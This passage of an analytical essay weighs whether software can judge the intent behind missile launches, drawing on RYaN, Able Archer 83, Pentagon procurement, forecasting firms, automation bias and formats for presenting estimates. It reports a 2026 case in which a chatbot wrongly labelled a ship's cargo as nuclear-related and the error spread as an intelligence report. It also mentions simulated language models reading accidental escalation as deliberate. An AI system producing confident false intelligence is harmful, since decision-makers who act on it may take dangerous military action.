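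RYaN was also hard to stop. By January 1985, a senior officer in Moscow had answered a colleague's question about it with what the Board's report calls "a strong Russian expletive". But monthly RYaN summaries continued until April 1989, by which time they described the end of the Cold War.

### Exercises and frightened opponents

An army rehearsing for war does many of the same things as an army starting one. The RYaN catalogue listed large exercises as indicators, and the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 also matched several other entries. During the manoeuvres leading up to it, the United States flew 16,000 soldiers to Europe in radio silence. In the exercise itself, staff put on protective suits against simulated chemical attacks and practised sending nuclear orders in a new format.

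A program could badly misread such a week if it treated the signs as independent. Suppose it assigns each of the three signs a ratio of ten, meaning the sign is ten times more likely before an attack than in an ordinary week. Multiplying the three ratios gives 1,000. But a single NATO exercise would produce all three signs, and during one they are almost as likely as before an attack, so the combined ratio should be close to one.

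Listing "exercise" among the explanations would correct the calculation, but the program would then need an estimate of how often NATO would hide an attack inside an exercise. Soviet planners firmly expected NATO to do this, since Warsaw Pact exercises against a surprise attack always had NATO striking out of a large manoeuvre. With that assumption in the program, a real exercise would look alarming again.

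The Americans faced the same problem in interpreting the Soviet response. Soviet aircraft made more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than in earlier years. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and routine flying stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. The Board thought these forces were either preparing to strike first or making sure they could strike back while trying not to provoke the attack they feared. The movement of warheads out of storage, one of the best indicators anyone has proposed, was consistent with both explanations.

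American officers in charge of the exercise did not raise the alert level of their forces. The Board attributed this decision to instinct, because nobody had briefed the officers on what the Soviet activity might mean. A program that treated "warheads leaving storage" as a sign of attack might well have recommended a higher alert, and RYaN officers had orders to look for that sign. Two such systems monitoring each other could raise the alarm on both sides even if nobody was planning an attack.

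American intelligence also did not understand the extent of the Soviet alert until weeks after the exercise, too late to help. Software might shorten that delay, but a satellite still has to pass overhead and a spy still has to find a safe way to report. When analysts have seen no preparations, it is often because the evidence has not reached them yet.

In June 1984 William Casey, the head of the CIA, sent President Reagan a memorandum that separated Soviet bluster from actions that required real sacrifice. The Soviet army had stopped lending its trucks for the harvest, and a tractor factory had switched to building tanks. These actions were good evidence that the Soviet leaders were worried, because a government that only wanted to frighten Western voters could have relied on speeches. But a worried government may be planning to strike first or only preparing to be attacked.

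### What the Pentagon asked for in 2026

The current American project closest to the supporters' idea is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, for which the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, sought bids in September 2026. The software is meant to combine radar and other sensor feeds, satellite images, live video, maps and classified intelligence reports. It should find "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts would miss, keep its models of foreign weapons up to date, assign events to particular actors or weapons, and give alerts with confidence scores.

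The five-second target for displaying new data is useful for radar tracks. It is less useful for intelligence reports, which may take analysts days to write and may contain mistakes that faster display does not correct.

DIU did not ask for a judgment about why an adversary has launched something. The notice does not define "predictive threat behaviors", but its other requirements concern objects, weapons and their performance, so the phrase most naturally refers to what a missile or satellite will do next. The notice does not mention demonstration shots or limited strikes. DIU counts testing against realistic cases in a bidder's favour but does not ask for proof that the confidence scores are calibrated.

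The software must record where each piece of data came from, and its reasoning must be transparent. This would have been very useful in Moscow in 1984, because a reader of the Greenham Common cable could have seen that its information came from a newspaper. The record would also help a program avoid counting one story three times when three agencies repeat it.

DIU allows the alerts to go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automatic process, or straight into "automated workflows" for tracking threats and commanding defences. The notice doesn't mention decisions about nuclear use, but a wrong label is harder to catch if it reaches other machines before it reaches a person. Bids closed on 24 September. The winner of a prototype agreement could receive a much larger production contract without another competition, so the choices made for the prototype may last. Large defence companies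 are already moving in the same direction. Military Times mentions partnerships between Northrop Grumman and Camgian and between BAE and Scale AI.

### Forecasting launches days ahead

Other American projects look for signs before launch, a period the military calls "left of launch" after its place on a timeline. The term covers stopping missiles on the ground by sabotage, cyberattack or bombing, as well as the intelligence needed to do so. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, has called left-of-launch attacks a core part of it.

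The article's main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for software to support strategic decisions. According to Fortune (2024), its system draws on more than 5,000 streams of data in 250 languages, including news and satellite sources. Anshu Roy, the chief executive, described the goal as "the ability to predict what your adversaries are likely to do". Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company, has written that it forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine better than the American government did.

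Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. Whether that is good depends on how hard the questions were. For a country that tests missiles on 20 days a year, a program that always predicts "no launch tomorrow" will be right about 95% of the time. For hard questions, such as which base a launch will come from, 78% might be excellent.

Analysts can check forecasts of test launches against actual launches, but accuracy on tests would not carry over to forecasts of an attack, which a government would try much harder to hide.

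Rhombus says it helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that could have looked like nuclear escalation "but was not". Nobody can know what would have happened without its help. But finding a harmless explanation for an alarming sign is probably the best use of wider data. This requires only a good explanation, such as routine maintenance, and there are past examples of maintenance to compare the activity with.

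The CIA has also used software more modestly. Linda Weissgold, a former deputy director of the agency, told Fortune that programs alerted analysts at night that something had come in. The alerts didn't describe the material because the details were secret, so the analyst had to go in and read it. An alert like that can waste an analyst's evening but can't lead them to a false conclusion.

Close tracking can also change what the other side does. Retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned about software that continuously tracks other states' nuclear forces. A state that fears losing its missiles on the ground may feel pressure to use them early. It may also scatter them at the first sign of trouble, which the software would then report as preparations for war.

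### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report circulating across the military claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN described the incident that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

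Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays an account of the incident from CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and called off the operation.

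The account depends on four anonymous sources, and the commands involved did not comment. CNN did not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One source called the report "entirely false". Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats, have asked for inspectors general to investigate this and another reported failure. Until the inspectors general investigate, the outline of the account is credible but its details are uncertain.

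Intelligence agencies made such mistakes before chatbots. In 1993 the United States insisted that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. But turning a guess into an official document now seems to take much less work. In 1984 the London station's urgent cable format made a newspaper story look like a secret, and in 2026 the second use of AI did much the same for a chatbot's error. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors have appeared elsewhere in American intelligence. Analysts feel pressure to produce reports faster, and no single set of rules governs how they use AI tools.

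The mistake was about what the ship was carrying. Missile warning systems likewise can't tell what a missile is carrying, and supporters of combined systems want to use intelligence reports to fill that gap. The officials in the spring had time to stop and check because a ship moves slowly, but a president with less than ten minutes to decide would not.

A false report can also do great damage when every sensor is working. In the earlier example of a stray test missile, the track had a likelihood ratio of 9,500, which raised an official's estimate from one in a million to about 1%. If a false report of warheads leaving storage had arrived the day before and raised the starting estimate to one in 1,000, the same track would have raised it to about 90%. Software could show the starting estimate and the likelihood ratio separately, with the origin of each, so that an officer could see that the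 90% depended on a single report and ask who or what had written it.

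## The argument that intent is a political judgment

Many writers on nuclear weapons think software cannot work out what a launching government wants, because intent is a political judgment. They can mean three things. Some mean that launch data fit several purposes equally well. Others mean that the attacker may have no settled purpose to detect, because its next move depends on the response. And some mean that even with a correct estimate, someone must still choose which error to risk, and only an accountable leader should make that choice. Writers often treat these claims as one, but the evidence for each is different.

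### Data that fit several purposes

Agahi (2026) made a typical version of the argument in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in November 2026. Agahi wrote that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the understanding of politics and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) had made a similar distinction in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. It expected software to predict well where physical laws govern the outcome, as with a ballistic missile's impact point, but thought the software might fail when it had to infer thoughts and intentions from actions.

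These writers agree partly because they draw on one another. Agahi cites SIPRI. SIPRI took the point about physical laws from *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and a related point from Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2021). All four works reason from general principles and military cases, and none includes an experiment on launch data, so their agreement is closer to one repeated argument than to four separate findings.

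The claim is too broad as Agahi words it. American crews decide whether a launch is a threat mainly by where the missile is going, which software can calculate. In the earlier example of a missile predicted to land on home territory, the aim point alone multiplied the odds of an attack by thousands. But the claim is right about a lone nuclear missile, because a demonstration shot and an opening attack can produce nearly the same data.

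The same difficulty arises with forces that are much easier to watch than a missile. In May 2024, shortly after Taiwan's new president took office, China held large air and naval exercises around the island. Taiwan tracked the ships and aircraft, but RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that observers could read the exercises as political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. Better tracking would not have settled which reading was correct, and the Chinese government may have had several of these purposes at once.

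But this is a limit on the data, so it applies to people as well. A general and a program looking at the same track face the same likelihood ratio. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) imagine an AI system that correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move. A worried official then makes the doubtful inference that the movement is possible preparation for an attack.

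People can do better than a program only if they have information it lacks. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist, gives an example from 5 October 1960 in an article in *Survival*, which RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarises in Russian. A new radar in Greenland warned NORAD of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty, but it was detecting echoes from the rising moon. One reason for officers to doubt the warning was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was then in New York attending the United Nations. A program built on fixed rules would have used that fact only if someone had included the leader's whereabouts in its rules. A modern language model with access to the news might well mention it unprompted, so the lack of context that Agahi describes is a limitation of particular systems and may not last.

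A system has no attacks to learn from, and Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that one trained on other crises might miss or misread the signals, because each nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. Hardly any officials have lived through a nuclear crisis, so they might miss or misread the signals too.

### Purposes that are not yet settled

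Horowitz and colleagues observe that intelligence services can follow a large military mobilisation but cannot know the thinking of senior leaders, who may not yet have decided whether to attack. Gregory Treverton, who later chaired the American National Intelligence Council, drew a similar, more general distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has an answer that somebody knows, such as how many missiles a country owns, while a mystery has no answer yet because it depends on future events. SIPRI adopts these terms and classes intentions and national resolve as mysteries.

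A demonstration shot is the clearest example, because the government that fires it is waiting to see what the other side does. It may have a written plan, such as stopping if the enemy stops and firing ten more missiles if the enemy fires one, and a spy could steal that plan. But if the leader intends to decide only after seeing the enemy's response, neither a sensor nor a spy could discover what the government will do next.

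The claim is much weaker for an opening attack. A government that plans to hit the enemy's capital first and send several hundred missiles ten minutes later has to decide that beforehand and give the orders. The launch that the defender most needs to recognise therefore has a purpose to detect, though launch data from the first missile may not reveal it.

An attacker's purpose can be estimated before it is settled, just as pollsters can forecast an election while many voters are undecided. But the estimate has to give a separate figure for each reply the victim might make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of the attacker's main force following is 25% if the victim waits, 50% if the victim fires one weapon back and 99% if the victim fires everything. A program that reported a single 58% chance of a large attack would be averaging the three, as though each reply were equally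 likely, and its figure would be wrong whichever reply the victim chose.

The estimate could also cause the large attack it predicts. A President alarmed by 58% might fire everything, and the attacker would then almost certainly fire its remaining missiles. Records of the war would label the first missile as the start of a large attack, so the program would appear to have been right.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, proposes estimates in the correct form, but for planning strikes rather than interpreting launches. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research organisation, wants a model of Chinese decision-making that predicts the reaction to each American option. In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional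 attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii.

Nobody could check those last two figures. To be 95% sure from experience alone that the chance of a strike on Hawaii was below 10%, the United States would have to raid Hainan 29 times without provoking such a strike. Peters argues that if AI models can predict an adversary's responses better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use them. That is reasonable, but evidence that the models predict better would have to come from ordinary crises, which may differ from nuclear ones in the ways Messmer describes. An experienced adviser who says "probably nothing, possibly Guam" has no better evidence, and the accuracy of that answer is harder to judge afterwards.

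### Choosing which mistake to risk

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether more missiles will follow. Judgment, in Georgia Tech's summary, means working out how best to act on one's goals and values. They argue that machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, so heavier use of AI will make people more important in war.

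The earlier example of two countries facing the same lone missile shows that prediction and judgment are separate. Leaders in both countries made the same prediction, but waiting was better for one country and firing for the other. A better prediction would not have made them agree unless it was nearly certain.

Real governments differ in a similar way. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues reported that American officials worried most about warning systems showing an attack when there was none, while Chinese officials worried more about their systems missing a surprise strike. China has built many more missiles since then, so its fear may have eased.

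This claim would hold however much software improved, and supporters of AI accept it. Peters says that humans should never give up authority over military courses of action or targets. But the claim does not show that software should have no role in estimating intent, because making an estimate differs from making a decision.

The argument does show that somebody has to choose the alarm threshold, the probability of attack above which a system raises an alarm. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be about 9%. Whoever sets it chooses which error to risk, perhaps years before the crisis, and may be an engineer or a contracts officer. Leaders who want to make that choice themselves have to decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, or at least know what ratio the system uses. Lin (2025) prefers the phrases "meaningful human control"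 and "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a bare promise of human control, because they draw attention to what the human is supposed to do.

Being accountable does not make leaders good at weighing what they are told. Slovic and Lin describe a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports in full. Respondents read about a winnable ground war with Iran that they could end sooner, with no more American troop deaths, by a nuclear strike on a major city. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those told it would kill 2 million, support was only four points lower, at 27.6%.

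The respondents then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1%, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller one. Next to the larger strike, 100,000 deaths apparently looked moderate. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information from AI cannot by itself ensure that leaders give suffering its proper weight, and they want institutions that protect leaders from their worst impulses. The respondents were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, without the advisers a president has. Still, they had the same accurate facts throughout, and their choices changed with the options they were offered.

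### How well people read intentions

Anyone who objects to machines reading intent has to compare them with people, whose record is poor. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders fit new information into what they already believe and tend to see an adversary's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. A leader with the second tendency would be slow to suspect an accident when a single missile appeared.

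Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compared leaders with their own intelligence services in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany, and the Carter and Reagan administrations facing the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and on whichever of the adversary's actions fitted their existing views. Intelligence services relied on counts of weapons and forces, their area of expertise. The KGB's VRYAN model also relied on things that could be counted.

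Neither leaders' personal impressions nor intelligence agencies' assessments are a dependable guide to intent. Neville Chamberlain came back from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing he could rely on Hitler's word. Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him that the Soviet Union was changing. He was largely right, at a time when American intelligence agencies were still concentrating on Soviet weapons. In September 1962, those agencies had jointly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, when the first missiles were already there.

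Nobody has a reliable error rate for judgments like these, because historians study the surprises far more than the correct guesses. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) provides the closest evidence. It scored many thousands of forecasts by 284 experts, who on average did worse than simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue. However, the questions covered months or years, and none involved a missile in flight.

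Stress can lead people to misread accurate data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Georgia Tech (2026) mentions the case while arguing that automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to automated output, is an old problem in military targeting. But the US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members, who had already tagged it as a possible fighter, reported that it was descending towards them. Seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the order to fire, and under pressure the crew saw the movement they expected from an attacker.

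Software might help most by keeping neglected explanations in view. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis studied the mistaken American belief in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. He thought the belief was a reasonable inference from the evidence, but that analysts had been far too certain and had not seriously considered other explanations of Saddam Hussein's behaviour. A program with a fixed list of explanations would show "accident" and "demonstration shot" every time, even to a frightened crew that had stopped thinking about them. This benefit comes from the list, and a more capable program without one might not provide it. The language models in Payne's simulated crises treated accidental escalation as deliberate, much as Jervis would have expected of people.

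### Advice and delegation

Supporters of AI say a leader who consults a program has not handed over the decision. Peters wants commanders to treat the model's output as one input among several. Agahi lists other uses that leave people in charge, such as spotting a faulty sensor from unusual readings. Messmer thinks faster warning could give leaders more time, which would help a lot when they have less than ten minutes.

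Governments have promised to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command carried both opportunities and risks. When War on the Rocks (2026) asked them to revisit the argument, they pointed to modest progress, above all China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. They also said that the Pentagon was clearly giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than uses in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

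The promise covers the order to launch, but not the intelligence analysis a president receives about what a launch probably means, which is where the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI spread across these supporting systems could give leaders false confidence in their understanding of events. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes how advice can turn into delegation without anybody deciding that it should. Operators who must act on huge volumes of information very quickly may rely on the machine so much that they in effect give up their own judgment. SIPRI adds that even people who fully understand a system may have no time to check its output.

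The evidence from the Iran war of 2026 is less clear than critics of AI suggest. Agahi treats the American strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments. But the former officials and other sources interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed human analysts who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Software that compared old and new images might have caught the error. Some of those sources may have had reasons to defend the technology, but failing to update a target list is a common human mistake.

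### Reports that stop short of a verdict

A machine can help people judge intent without stating a conclusion itself. The most cautious design reports only what the sensors measured. One suggestion, for example, is that Petrov's screen should have reported a "flash" instead of a "missile strike". For a real launch, such a report might list one missile, its launch site, its heading, the strip of possible targets, and the areas that no sensor was monitoring for a second missile. This design would not prevent a mistake like the one on the *Vincennes*, whose crew misread accurate data.

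A program could instead report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the officials. If the program had started from even odds, it would replace a 94% probability of attack with the statement that the data are about 16 times as likely under an attack as without one. An official who had put the chance of attack at one in 1,000 would then arrive at about 1.5%.

People turn such statements around, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. A juror hears that the evidence is 16 times as likely if the defendant is guilty, and concludes that the odds of guilt are 16 to 1. An official who made that mistake would arrive back at 94%. Presenting counts instead of percentages partly remedies this. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that people solved problems of this kind about 46% of the time when they saw counts, such as "10 of every 1,000 patients", and 16% of the time when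 they saw percentages. A warning centre could use counts for tests and satellite launches, which it has records of, but it has no counts for demonstration shots.

The best format for assessing a launch that may be nuclear is one that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended for human analysts. The Board thought the most serious defect in the American estimates of 1984 was that they gave one confident answer about Soviet fears. On matters of national survival, it wanted analysts to set out alternative explanations and compare the risks of being wrong about each. The table applies that advice to a single missile heading for a remote airfield, using invented figures. It uses the same harm scale as before, in which starting a general war by mistake scores 100, and again assumes that the country has submarines that would survive an attack.

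| Explanation | Probability | Harm if leaders wrongly rule it out | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch | 5% | 80: they answer a mistake with nuclear weapons | 4 |
| Demonstration shot | 35% | 100: they answer a message with general war | 35 |
| Limited strike | 25% | 100: they answer a small attack with general war | 25 |
| Opening attack | 35% | 10: they lose their land-based missiles | 3.5 |

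A one-word verdict would mean choosing between a demonstration shot and an opening attack, which are equally likely here. That would be a bad way to decide because, as the last column shows, wrongly ruling out an accident carries slightly more expected harm than wrongly ruling out an opening attack, although the accident is one-seventh as likely. For a country that could lose its whole arsenal, the harm score of 10 would become 100, and the last row would score 35. A program can do the multiplication, but political leaders would have to supply the harm column before a crisis.

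The format has its own weaknesses. The survey about Iran suggests that adding a row could change how people see the other rows. SIPRI warns that the layout and wording of a system's output could shape leaders' choices. However they are produced, the probabilities in the table rest on opinions about an adversary's war plans.

Simulation can show how far the answers depend on such opinions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, runs a language model through a crisis hundreds of times under varying conditions and studies the spread of outcomes. Its stated goal is exploration, not prediction. If 70 of 100 runs end in nuclear use, that result describes the model and its instructions, and an official should not read it as a 70% chance of war.

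### When a score becomes a verdict

Numbers at least have fixed meanings, whereas people interpret verbal estimates differently. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. But people can also read too much into a precise number. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, imagines a senior official who learns from AI that a launch is 94% probable and cannot reconstruct the reasoning. The Center argues that such opaque output biases people towards acting. The 94% is also only the probability that a launch has happened, which an official in a hurry could easily mistake for the probability of an attack.

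The flight-simulator experiments already described suggest that many people would defer to the score. A case closer to the military one comes from the 2003 Iraq war, when Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Army investigators found that automation bias was a factor. According to Horowitz and colleagues, operators had the final say over firing in both cases but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Requiring a human to approve each shot had not produced independent judgment, and the investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot units.

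The officers who questioned their warning systems in 1960 and 1983 were using new ones. Messmer notes that Petrov knew his system was relatively untested, and the Greenland radar had only just begun operating. A system with 20 years of accurate reports would not give its users that reason for doubt. They could easily extend the trust it earned on tests and satellite launches to its judgments about a launch's purpose, which its record does not cover.

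People can also trust software too little, as in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that Horowitz and colleagues cite. The same researchers found that people become more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it, even slightly. A warning program could ask officials for their own prior and show how the answer changes. That would keep the political part of the estimate visible and make it harder to mistake the result for a sensor measurement.

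Training might help too. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which people may use decision-support software, and that operators in lethal operations pass examinations on its limits. Those rules could cover the crews at Buckley and the staff of Strategic Command. But a president doesn't have to pass an examination, and would have the least time to ask what the score meant.
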